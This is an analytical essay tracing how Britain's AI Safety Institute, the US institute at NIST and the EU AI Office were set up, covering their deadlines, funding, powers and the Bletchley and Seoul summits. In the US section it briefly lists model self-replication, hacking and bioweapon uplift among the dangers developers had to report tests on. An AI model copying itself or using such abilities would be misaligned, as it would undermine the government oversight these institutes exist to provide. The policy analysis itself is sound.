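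The government had still not decided whether Britain should have its own language model or use other people's. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) hearing on 28 November that he saw advantages in a national model in principle, but wanted to wait for evidence. New computing centres in Bristol, Cambridge and Edinburgh would keep the option open. He expected more capable models to appear over the next year and make the choice clearer.

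The public-service work dispersed among departments. Camrose told the committee that departments such as education and health were each working out their own uses, and that he did not expect models serving several departments until 2024. The pilots promised in April should have begun by about 24 October. Neither Sunak's speech two days later nor the launch paper mentions them, and Camrose did not bring them up when the committee's chair asked how public services might use language models. The public promise had lapsed, though some pilots may have gone ahead quietly inside departments.

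The taskforce's role also changed. In April it was supposed to help steer the national investment in computing, but by November the institute was only a user with priority access to the new machines.

In April the government described the original £100 million as start-up money for capability and adoption. In October Sunak presented the same sum as more than any other country had spent on AI safety. That comparison was misleading if it counted the whole sum, because the government had first promised much of it for other things. However, government budgets often change purpose after an announcement, and the taskforce had begun to build a safety team.

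The later institute did not take the two tasks back. Now called the AI Security Institute, it describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and researching how to reduce them.

### What the government settled in time, and what it put off

By 2 November the institute had a name, a place in the department, a chair, three functions and agreements to work with the United States and Singapore. Many of these came directly from the taskforce, whose advisory board and researchers moved to the institute. The government had also collected public support. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quotes the heads or senior executives of seven technology companies and several governments, including Germany's, which said it was "interestedly taking notice".

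Six days before the summit delegates met, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a longer-term institute. The decision therefore cannot have depended on what the delegates said, although Hogarth's February 2024 report described it as an outcome of the summit. More likely, the government prepared the institute as something to announce at the summit, and two days of praise helped to justify a decision it had already made.

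The launch paper calls the taskforce "a permanent feature of the AI ecosystem", yet the government proposed no law to establish the institute. It remained a departmental unit that ministers could reorganise when they liked. This fitted their general preference for speed over formal structure. They had let the AI Council, an older advisory body, close in the same year. Camrose told the Lords that the council's quarterly meetings had slowed the department down, because officials were always preparing for the next one or responding to the last. He preferred a pool of experts officials could consult as needed.

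The institute launched before several decisions had been made. It had no chief executive, and the department was still appointing one at the end of November. Officials planned to consult outside partners on the first research agenda. They had not settled the terms on which companies would give the institute access to their models, or what would happen if a company ignored a bad result.

The delay in appointing a chief executive seems to have resulted from the summit timetable, because the Prime Minister had announced the institute only a week earlier, leaving little time for a search. The questions about access and enforcement were harder. The government had chosen a voluntary system and depended on the companies' goodwill, so more time would not necessarily have answered them.

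Regulation is the clearest case. In September ministers told Parliament that they would publish their response to the consultation after the summit, to take the summit's results into account. They had promised the response by the end of the year but published it in February 2024.

The summit also gave the institute new obligations. The institute provided the secretariat for an international scientific report chaired by Bengio. When Camrose told the Lords what the month-old institute was doing, he began with preparations for the next summit, in South Korea. By early February its staff had been to Seoul twice. They also faced a different kind of deadline, because the government expected companies to release powerful new models in 2024 and had told the staff to be ready to test them.

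### Why the purpose changed

Sunak's own interest is one explanation for the change, and it fits the dates fairly well. In April the taskforce already had a safety role with an international ambition. The Downing Street statement of 24 May, issued after a meeting he led, mentioned that role alongside a discussion of existential threats. But public documents seldom show how a prime minister formed a view, and the people who described the meeting to TIME had some reason to emphasise his foresight.

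In his October speech, Sunak (2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*) credited the experts. He quoted their statement on the risk of extinction and argued that leaders had to take such warnings seriously when they came from the technology's own developers. The statement appeared too late to have started the change, because the Downing Street meeting had already discussed existential threats about a week earlier. It could still have strengthened the case for a summit, since the government cited it on 7 June. Concern had also grown more widely during the spring. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, mentioned "heightened concern around societal-scale risks" in its response to the white paper (CLTR's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*).

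Advisers were in place early enough to influence the taskforce. Clifford was advising ministers on it in April, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, then the department's only frontier AI researcher, joined that month. Hogarth later credited Rajkumar with a real influence on the government's safety work. Lizzie Greenhalgh, a civil servant, told the Lords that the AI Council had also helped create the taskforce. These accounts are compatible, since many people could have argued for the same thing, but the public record does not show whose advice counted most.

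Hogarth and the researchers he recruited arrived after the first signs of the change, so they are more likely to have influenced what kind of safety work the taskforce did than whether it did any. By September its staff included people from DeepMind, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, the group that had published the extinction statement. Christiano, who sat on its advisory board, had co-founded the organisation that housed ARC Evals. The taskforce had few other places to find people with the right experience. These groups already worked on dangerous capabilities and loss of control, so it is not surprising that the taskforce concentrated on the same problems.

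The government had diplomatic ambitions from the start. In the March white paper, ministers wanted Britain to lead the global conversation on regulating AI. In *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June, Sunak (2023) told the industry that the country had to act quickly to remain one of the world's technology capitals. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported that he would present Britain as a possible home for a global regulator. According to Verdict, when journalists in Washington asked why the United States should listen to a "mid-sized" country, he replied that Britain was a global leader in AI.

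This ambition hardly changed between March and November, so it cannot by itself explain why the taskforce changed. But it may explain why safety was so attractive once it was on the agenda. Britain was unlikely to outspend American companies on building models, but no other government had a team that could test them.

The summit's effect is easiest to see from June onwards. Safety research became a key focus in the announcement that tied it to the summit, and the government renamed the taskforce eight weeks before the summit opened. Camrose partly accepted this explanation when the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, pressed him on the change. He acknowledged a shift in emphasis since the white paper and said the government had put so much effort into the taskforce, the institute and the summit that much of what it said was "necessarily" about safety.

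Still, ministers included the capability and public-service aims in their descriptions of the taskforce until late September. This suggests that the warnings and Sunak's interest strengthened a safety role the taskforce had held since April, that the summit made safety the first priority, and that the launch gave ministers an occasion to drop the other aims. This sequence would be less clear if planning for the summit began well before 24 May, since the same discussions could then have led to both the summit and the new emphasis on safety. A team of safety researchers might also have handed procurement and public-service pilots to other officials anyway, because that work requires different skills.

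### Extreme risks and present harms

Critics thought the government was focusing too much on hypothetical catastrophes and too little on the harm AI was already doing, or on laws that might prevent it. In the week the taskforce changed its name, the Trades Union Congress set up its own AI taskforce to press for new laws protecting workers. It planned to publish a bill on AI and employment in early 2024. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* reported this alongside a warning from MPs that time was running out to pass AI legislation before 2025.

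Gill and Shepley (2023) wrote in *Government*, for the think tank Institute for Government, that ministers must also prioritise preparing Britain itself for AI. The CBI (2023), which represents employers, wanted work on frontier risks balanced with immediate help for governance and adoption. But it welcomed Sunak's promise not to rush into regulation, while the unions wanted close to the opposite. The critics agreed that the government's attention was too narrow but disagreed about what it was neglecting.

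By the time of the Lords hearing, the AI Council and the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, had both ended. The Bishop of Leeds asked what had happened to ethics and whether the new institute employed ethicists. Camrose did not know whether it did. An official, Sam Cannicott, replied that the institute would study harms to society and would need ethicists for that. He said Rumman Chowdhury, a former member of the centre's board, was now closely involved.

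The government maintained that it was dealing with both kinds of risk. Sunak promised that the institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. Effects on society were one of the institute's four areas for early evaluations. Outside the institute, the central risk team covered all AI risks, and regulators were acting in their own fields. For instance, the competition authority had reviewed the market for foundation models, and the medicines regulator had published a plan for AI in medical devices.

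This answer is fair on paper, but the institute's early work leaned towards severe risks. Chowdhury had stepped back as a research director by February 2024, a few months after her appointment was announced. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, joined then to lead the work on AI's effects on society, so the institute had not abandoned it. But the tests it had reported by May 2024 did not cover those effects. The central risk team was also much less visible than the institute. Greenhalgh could not tell the Lords the team's budget, whereas Camrose could put the institute's total at about £400 million.

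The claim that extreme risks displaced regulation is weaker. Ministers had decided in March against early legislation, before the summit and before safety became the taskforce's main job. Sunak's October line that Britain would not "rush to regulate" continued that policy. The summit did delay the UK government's response to the consultation, but the response kept the approach of working through existing regulators. Donelan defended that approach as robust enough to deal with harms to society, misuse and autonomous systems. The government might well have reached the same position without the summit.

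Safety work most clearly displaced the programme for national capability and public services. The April plan had set aside no money for studying bias or protecting workers, so the taskforce's change of purpose took no funding from that work. It could still have drawn ministers' time and public attention away from it, which is harder to measure. Camrose told the committee that the government had talked too much about innovation in March and too much about safety afterwards, and that he wished it could give the two equal emphasis.

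## How the United States created its institute in 2023

On 1 November 2023, the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced at Bletchley Park that her department would create an institute inside NIST, the federal standards agency. Britain had a team of researchers before it created its institute, but the United States did not. The institute also had no director and no money of its own. NIST already had a long list of tasks with due dates, however, from the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed two days earlier.

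### From voluntary promises to an order

In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to help companies and agencies find and reduce the harm an AI system might do.

That spring Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff who ran the White House's AI strategy, met critics of the technology industry. They told him that new models would soon find security flaws in computer code and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. According to the profile *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, the meeting strengthened his belief that generative AI could upend American life. Congress had failed to pass a privacy law the year before and was unlikely to pass new rules, so the White House had to rely on the president's own powers and whatever the companies would agree to.

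In May the White House called in the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic and gave them a month to suggest rules for themselves. In July it announced voluntary commitments, including outside testing of models before release, and by the autumn 15 companies had signed. Some critics called the promises toothless. Officials replied that this was what they could get in a month. The White House had set that deadline itself, before Britain announced a summit, so the quick and fairly soft result did not depend on one.

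### How far the summit set the date

In July the White House also announced that an executive order would follow, and in September Biden promised it for the autumn, according to *White House to unveil sweeping AI executive order next week*, a Washington Post report carried in News India Times. Sunak had announced his summit in June, at first without an exact date.

Four people familiar with the plans told the Post that the White House would release the order two days before the summit. On Tuesday 24 October, the White House sent out invitations to the signing, although the text could still change. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that Biden and his aides settled the final version that Thursday, in a meeting scheduled for 30 minutes that lasted 70.

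The most direct evidence of pressure concerns Vice President Kamala Harris, who represented the United States at the summit. Several officials told POLITICO, in an article included in the Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024), that she had pushed for a finished order and other announcements to take to London. One of them described her asking in June how to get the order done "as fast as possible" now that the White House had announced it. The Post dates that announcement to July, so the official probably had the month wrong. Her aides also had an interest in showing she was in charge.

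The main evidence on when the United States planned its institute comes from one unnamed British official quoted in Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), who said that the Americans had told Britain of their plan months earlier and had timed the announcement to coincide with the summit. If so, the American institute was not a hurried response to Sunak's speech of 26 October, even though the announcement came only six days later. But the official had a reason to play down any rivalry. Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, had called the American timing "insensitive", and some British executives and lawmakers suggested that Washington wanted to overshadow Sunak, according to The Star's *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023).

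The White House also made several other AI announcements on the same day as the institute. Its *Fact Sheet* (2023) lists draft rules for federal agencies' use of AI, 31 countries' support for a declaration on military AI, and more than $200 million in pledges from ten foundations. At least some of these were probably timed for that day.

Still, the order would almost certainly have come without a summit. Texas Public Radio (2023) described it as months in the making, the European Union was close to agreeing its own law, and Biden had told his chief of staff that "we can't move at a normal government pace". The summit seems to have determined the exact date and perhaps shortened the final stage by some weeks.

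The Bletchley summit probably mattered more to the institute than to the executive order. The order never mentions a safety institute, and NIST could have carried out its new tasks through its existing AI programme. Without an audience at Bletchley, the administration would have had less reason to give this work a separate name and a director, or to promise a partnership with Britain.

### An order made of clocks

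An executive order is a president's instruction to the agencies under presidential control. It cannot provide money that Congress has not approved. Much of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) directs specific officials to complete specific tasks within a set number of days. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) count more than 100 actions for over 50 federal bodies.

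Most of the deadlines in President Biden's executive order on AI ran from 30 October 2023. The 90-day deadline fell on 28 January 2024, the 270-day deadline on 26 July, and the 365-day deadline on 29 October, a week before the presidential election. The law firm Akin Gump pointed out the election timing in *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*.

Other deadlines depended on when an earlier task was finished. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on ways of labelling and detecting AI-generated content, then 180 days from the date of that report to write guidance, so a late report would also push back the deadline for the guidance. NIST finished a plan for work on global standards on 26 July 2024, so a progress report was due 180 days later, on 22 January 2025. President Trump revoked the order two days before the progress report was due,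 as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records.

The drafters also had to deal with deadlines that fell in the wrong order. Developers of the most powerful models had to start reporting their safety tests to the government after 90 days, but NIST had 270 days to write guidance on how to run such tests. In the six months between, companies had to report whatever tests they had run on a short list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons, discovery of software flaws and a model's ability to copy itself.

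The same problem arose over which models to cover. Until the Commerce Department wrote a technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

This structure, which set many legal deadlines for later work, helped the White House meet the summit date. Biden could sign the order in October before anyone in government had decided what a good safety test looked like, because NIST had until the following July to work that out.

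A new White House AI Council had the job of pressing agencies to act on time, although no court would fine them for being late. Reed chaired the council as deputy chief of staff for policy.

The table lists the main tasks for NIST and the rest of the Commerce Department. The delivery dates come from the published documents, except in the first row, where the date comes from the White House's announcement. Araujo and colleagues also give the date of the global standards plan.

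| Task | Days allowed | Due | What appeared | Early or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make developers report on their most powerful models | 90 | 28 January 2024 | Duty in force, announced 29 January | About on time |
| Propose rules making cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers | 90 | 28 January 2024 | Proposed rule, 29 January | One day late |
| Propose rules on how foreign resellers of cloud services check customers' identities | 180 | 27 April 2024 | Part of the same proposed rule | Three months early |
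| Report on labelling and detecting AI content | 240 | 26 June 2024 | Public draft in April, final text in November | Draft two months early, final text five months late |
| Guidance on risk and secure software for generative AI | 270 | 26 July 2024 | Final texts, 26 July | On the day |
| Guidance on testing powerful models for dangerous uses | 270 | 26 July 2024 | Public draft, 26 July | Draft on the day |
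| Plan for work on global standards | 270 | 26 July 2024 | Final text, 26 July | On the day |
| Report on models whose weights anyone can download | 270 | 26 July 2024 | Published 30 July | Four days late |
| Guidelines on differential privacy, a way of protecting individuals in a data set | 365 | 29 October 2024 | Draft in December 2023, final text in March 2025 | Draft ten months early, final text four months late |

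Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, said in December 2024 that the administration had completed "100 percent of those deliverables on time" (*International AI Policy*, 2024, the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank). His claim is roughly right if a public draft counts as delivery. It also helps his claim that day 90 was a Sunday and that the report on downloadable models may have reached the president before it was published. On a stricter reading, some of the most technical work was late or unfinished. The order required NIST to "establish" guidelines for testing, and a draft open for comment does not quite meet that requirement.

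This is still a much better record than that of the companies that promised safety frameworks before the Paris summit, eight of which missed the date. The comparison isn't entirely fair because, unlike companies, civil servants answer to the president. The record also shows only whether a document existed by its deadline. An agency that must publish within 270 days will publish something by then, and NIST released at least four documents on day 270.

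### Why NIST

In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) explained the choice of NIST by citing its "long history of producing scientifically grounded definitions, metrics, and frameworks". Much of AI evaluation is a measurement problem. Two laboratories that test the same model should get the same result, and the result should be valid outside the laboratory. NIST had worked on such problems in other fields for more than a century, but it had far less experience with the dangers of large language models.

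The White House had used the Commerce Department, the agency's parent, this way before. In a 2021 order on cybersecurity, it told the department to write standards for companies that sold software to the government, hoping the rest of the industry would follow.

NIST also had good relations with companies, which had helped to write the risk framework. In remarks published by NIST (2023), a speaker at the institute's first workshop, on 17 November, called this "a long tradition of collaboration". The hosts had reason to say so, but the response to the institute's consortium supports the claim. Raimondo announced the consortium, an advisory and research group for outside organisations, at Bletchley. NIST (2023) called for members the next day, and more than 200 had joined by February 2024. Joining required little of a company, though, and gave it a say in standards it might later have to meet.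 In private, AI companies worried about the growing number of institutes that wanted to look inside their models, according to the POLITICO article.

The choice also avoided going through Congress, which was still in the early stages of debating AI. A 2020 law had already given NIST work on AI standards, so Raimondo could set up the institute within NIST. In this respect the institute resembles the 245 agencies that Howell and Lewis counted as founded by presidents and their appointees without legislation. Such agencies have tended not to last as long as those created by legislation.

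Finally, NIST does not regulate AI companies, which suited the administration's approach. Buchanan compared AI with the early railways, where agreed safety standards reduced accidents and let trains run faster. He said the AI standards he had in mind were mostly non-regulatory. The White House still expected regulators to use the institute's work. In its fact sheet, it promised technical guidance for agencies considering rules on issues such as algorithmic discrimination and the labelling of AI content.

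The government did have the power to make companies report on powerful models, under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order gave that power to the Secretary of Commerce and limited it to collecting information. Companies had to disclose their own test results, but they did not have to let the institute run tests.

Biden placed some of the most sensitive testing outside the institute, in the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. He gave the department 270 days to plan and start building tools for judging whether a model's output could pose nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The United States thus divided testing between departments from the start, unlike Britain, which brought testing for these threats into one institute.

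### What the choice cost

Congress had not set aside any money for the institute when it began, so NIST had to start the work from its existing resources while also meeting the order's deadlines. In March 2024 Congress voted $10 million specifically to set up the institute, as Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute* reports. By then the first four months and the order's 90-day deadlines had passed. The shortage also showed in the institute's offices in Maryland and Colorado, which TIME described as "moldy".

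Congress had no part in designing the institute, so it raised questions afterwards. In December 2023 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee, which oversees NIST, wrote to the agency about its plan to fund outside research through the institute. They objected that NIST had not announced a competition for the grants or explained how it would choose the recipients. They also doubted the quality of some AI safety research, much of which had not been peer reviewed.

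These were reasonable questions about public money, but NIST had few specialists of its own and a July deadline, and the quickest way to get expertise was to pay people who already had it. Most of those people worked in a small field that published outside the usual journals. An open competition would have addressed part of the committee's complaint, but it would have taken months NIST did not have.

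A bill in Congress might have dealt with such objections before the institute opened and given it a budget and a legal basis, but the bill might also have failed or taken years. The Biden administration instead chose a weaker body that it could create at once, as Roosevelt had done with his fair employment commission in 1941.

### The first year

In February 2024, fourteen weeks after the announcement, Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had helped write the executive order, as director. Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on the risk framework, became chief technology officer. Neither came from a company or research group that built or tested frontier models.

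In the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Kelly said that the institute's "first priority" would be the tasks the order had given to NIST. The order's legal deadlines therefore shaped the institute's early work, and most of those tasks were to write documents. The institute might have written the same guidance anyway, but the order made it urgent, while setting no deadline for testing any particular model.

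The day after naming Kelly, Raimondo announced the consortium's members. The Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* described them as more than 200 "leading AI stakeholders".

Summits still affected the timing of two steps that had no legal due date. On 1 April Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed the partnership that Raimondo had promised at Bletchley. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, she called it "the culmination of that commitment". The institute's strategic vision is dated 20 May, the day before the Seoul summit opened. It argues that AI can be beneficial only if it is safe and that safety depends on science.

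In August, almost ten months after Bletchley, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to models before release. No summit was near and the order had set no date for such agreements, so they are slight evidence against the idea that institutes get things done only near a deadline. The agreements came soon after the rush of documents in July, and the staff may have had more time by then.

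The last major step of the Biden years was a memorandum on AI and national security. Under the order, White House officials had 270 days to send the president a draft. Biden issued the final version on 24 October 2024, 360 days after the order and twelve days before the election. Buchanan counted the memorandum among the deliverables that were on time, but only the draft could have met the 270-day deadline.

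Buchanan explained that the government needed such a document because private companies paid for frontier AI and the government had little control over what they released. By contrast, the Department of Defense had paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, space technology and the internet, so officials had understood those technologies and could influence them.

Unlike the executive order, the memorandum named the institute. The institute was to test new frontier models and work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. It also had 180 days to seek voluntary pre-release tests of at least two models. That period ended on 22 April 2025, three months into the next presidency.

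The memorandum also narrowed the institute's focus. In November 2023 the White House had listed discrimination and privacy among its concerns, alongside dangerous capabilities. A panellist at the CSIS event thought the executive order and the memorandum read as if different administrations had written them. Buchanan answered that the same people had written both and that the documents were consistent. But the emphasis had clearly moved towards national security before the government changed.

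### Compared with Britain

The United States used the summit to announce an institute it had yet to build, whereas the British government announced one based on a team it had already assembled. With this head start, the British institute had tested models for dangerous abilities by May 2024, while the American one had published plans and drafts.

Britain's institute started several months earlier, had far more money, and did not have to compete for attention with a list of more than 100 federal actions. Any of these differences could explain why it tested models sooner than the US institute, so the comparison doesn't show that a government should set up a body before announcing it.

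The United States had advantages that had little to do with timing. Most leading AI companies are American, and from January 2024 they had a legal duty to report to the Commerce Department, whereas Britain relied entirely on their goodwill. TIME wrote that the American institute might be better placed to access the most powerful models if the two governments stopped cooperating. The order's deadlines also let outsiders check whether NIST had published its guidance by 26 July. The British government, by contrast, had promised public-service pilots within six months and let the date pass without comment.

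## How the European Union built an AI regulator to dates set in law

The EU's AI Office can require a company to hand over information, test its models and prepare a fine, while the British and American institutes can only ask for cooperation. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Act sets the Office's main deadlines, and only another law can change them. Politicians agreed on those dates when a European election was six months away, which gave them a political deadline of their own.

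### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI systems by their intended use. It would have banned a few uses, imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants, and left most of the rest alone. A general-purpose model did not fit this scheme because it has no single use. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on another developer's model would have had to show that the tool was safe, although only that developer could change the model.

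National governments negotiate EU laws through the Council. They had added general-purpose AI to their version by 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT was released, so they were already discussing the subject before the release. However, they left the Commission to work out the duties later. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed much firmer rules, with duties that applied directly to developers of foundation models.

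Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for the governments. It favoured strict rules for the most capable models and lighter ones for the others. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed this, and the talks stalled. In a joint paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", initially without penalties. They argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. They also worried that European developers such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany could less easily afford compliance than their American rivals.

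Parliament's negotiators wanted binding rules, partly because codes without penalties would leave the legal risk with firms that build on other companies' models. That was a strong objection, but a binding duty to test models was hard to write without agreed tests.

### The December 2023 agreement

Spain's Council presidency ended on 31 December 2023, and the European elections were due on 6–9 June 2024. Parliament would hold its last votes before the elections in April, and lawyers and translators needed weeks to prepare the text. After the elections, new members with different priorities might have reopened the whole law. Belgium, which held the next presidency, could have finished the talks in January, so December was a political target rather than the last possible moment.

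The final talks began on 6 December and ended late on the 8th with a two-tier compromise. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the duties in each tier. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyber-attacks. The Act presumes such a risk above 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order.

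France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to regulate themselves. The law imposes duties instead, but it keeps part of their idea by letting a company follow a code of practice to show that it meets those duties.

Negotiators also gave the Commission sole authority over general-purpose models and created the AI Office and a scientific panel to help the Commission. Parliament first proposed the office, according to hackadayblog's *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), which summarises a Euractiv report. It did so before the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, raised the idea at the Bletchley summit in November. During the talks, negotiators reduced the office from something like an agency to a body inside the Commission.

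The Act specifies who can demand access to a model and who must act on a bad evaluation result, both of which Britain and the United States had left open. It leaves the technical details of a proper evaluation to the code, much as Biden had left them to NIST. Both haste and disagreement may partly explain that choice. *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (Munch, 2024) describes months of "fierce negotiations" between member states.

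### An office inside the Commission

On 24 January 2024, the Commission decided to establish the Office while Parliament and the Council were still examining the December deal on the Act, as Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’* reported. Member states approved the text nine days later. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), the Office came into being on 21 February "as a matter of urgency", more than five months before the Act took effect.

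Even the EU began with an executive decision, the shortcut ministers also took in London and Washington, but in the EU a statute with real powers was already on its way.

The decision placed the Office inside DG CONNECT, the directorate-general for digital policy, and under that department's annual plan. The Office was to draw its first officials from the department's staff and its money from an existing EU programme. This allowed a quick start but left the Office with little formal independence. The commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, is responsible for both the EU's technology policy and enforcing the Act.

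The Office also has two jobs that can conflict. It develops tests, watches for unforeseen risks and investigates possible breaches of the Act, but must also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI. Unlike Britain, the EU kept both jobs in one body.

The Office's structure reflects this. Kroet (2024) reported in May that it would be a restructured version of an existing unit, under Lucilla Sioli, who already ran the Commission's work on AI. The new structure took effect on 16 June 2024, according to CMS's *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, with five units:

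- excellence in AI and robotics;
- regulation and compliance;
- AI safety;
- innovation and policy coordination;
- AI for societal good.

According to TechRepublic's *What is the EU’s AI Office?*, the office's compliance unit is responsible for investigations and sanctions. The European Commission now lists six units and two advisers in the office.

The scientific panel took much longer. The Act's chapter on governance applied from August 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, two months before the Office could enforce the rules on models (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel has 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, with no more than three from any country. The Commission says the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher, as chair.

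Besides advising, the panel can vote by simple majority to send the Office an alert about a model. The Commission can then request documents, evaluate the model or classify it as a systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. This gives outside scientists a formal way to start an inquiry that officials might prefer to avoid, though the Commission decides whether to act.

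### Dates and delivery

Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service, last updated in October 2026. The new dates for high-risk systems come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that set them. The date for the procedural rules comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

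| Step | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Began on the day |
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, then August 2025 | Standards bodies missed both dates; the first standard appeared in October 2026 |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Began on the day, without fines |
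| National authorities to supervise AI systems | 2 August 2025 | Late in some countries |
| Power to enforce the duties on models | 2 August 2026 | Began on the day |
| Procedural rules for evaluations and fines | Needed by 2 August 2026 | In force on 10 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | Lawmakers moved the date to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Lawmakers moved the date to 2 August 2028 |

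The code of practice missed its own deadline but was published 23 days before the duties it was meant to explain took effect on 2 August 2025. The later date mattered more because the Commission could have imposed common rules itself if the code had not been ready by then, which gave companies and officials a reason to finish.

Independent experts drafted the code, and the Office consulted hundreds of companies, researchers and campaign groups. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's duties in some other way. Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

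The code also gives companies less legal certainty than a standard would. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law unless regulators show otherwise, but following the code creates no such presumption. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write a standard for general-purpose models. The legal date therefore forced decisions before standards existed, and the code served in their place.

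Nothing filled this gap for high-risk systems. The Commission had asked two European standards organisations for the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final. When they missed the first deadline, the Commission extended it by only four months, and they missed the new one too. The organisations depend on committees of outside experts who have to reach agreement, and the Commission cannot make them agree by setting a deadline.

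### The law that moved the dates

Virkkunen had opposed delaying the Act and stressed that the standards had to be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. On 19 November 2025 the Commission nevertheless proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that would postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Parliament and the Council blamed the change on delays with the standards and national authorities.

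Unless the Omnibus became law before 2 August 2026, companies would have to obey the high-risk rules without the standards. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed about how to treat products that already had their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a deal on 7 May, and the two institutions adopted it in June (Digital Policy Alert). The official text was published on 24 July, nine days before the high-risk rules would have applied. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* described the timing as "at the very last minute".

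This is another example of the deadline effect. EU lawmakers needed a majority in Parliament and the support of enough governments to change a date, and the process took seven months.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only gave Brussels more time. In her view, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and delaying them does not change that. Her criticism of the new dates is fair, but lawmakers also used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent and to give the AI Office a larger role.

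On 2 August 2026 the Office became the sole supervisor of AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, such as a company's chatbot running on its own model. It also began supervising AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remained responsible for some areas, including law enforcement, border control and banking.

For these systems, Office staff can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its employees. The Office can make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover. Companies can challenge the Office's decisions in the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission's powers over the models themselves come from other parts of the Act.

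The law set a date for the Office's enforcement powers but did not guarantee the staff to use them. Lawmakers added a requirement that the Office receive "adequate resources", but made this subject to the normal budget process and gave no figure. Days before enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

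Lawmakers postponed the dates for high-risk systems but kept those for general-purpose models. Two explanations fit this equally well. One is that the Commission controlled most of the work on models, whereas the high-risk rules also depended on 27 governments and the standards bodies. The other is political. The high-risk rules affect a great many European businesses, which had good reason to ask for a delay, while the rules on the most capable models fall mainly on a few companies, most of them American.

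### First use of the powers

The approaching date affected the Office's position before its powers began. In spring 2026 the Commission wanted access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, but could not yet demand it. A spokesman said that once the powers began in August, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). A regulator can use a known start date as a threat, but companies also know how long they can wait.

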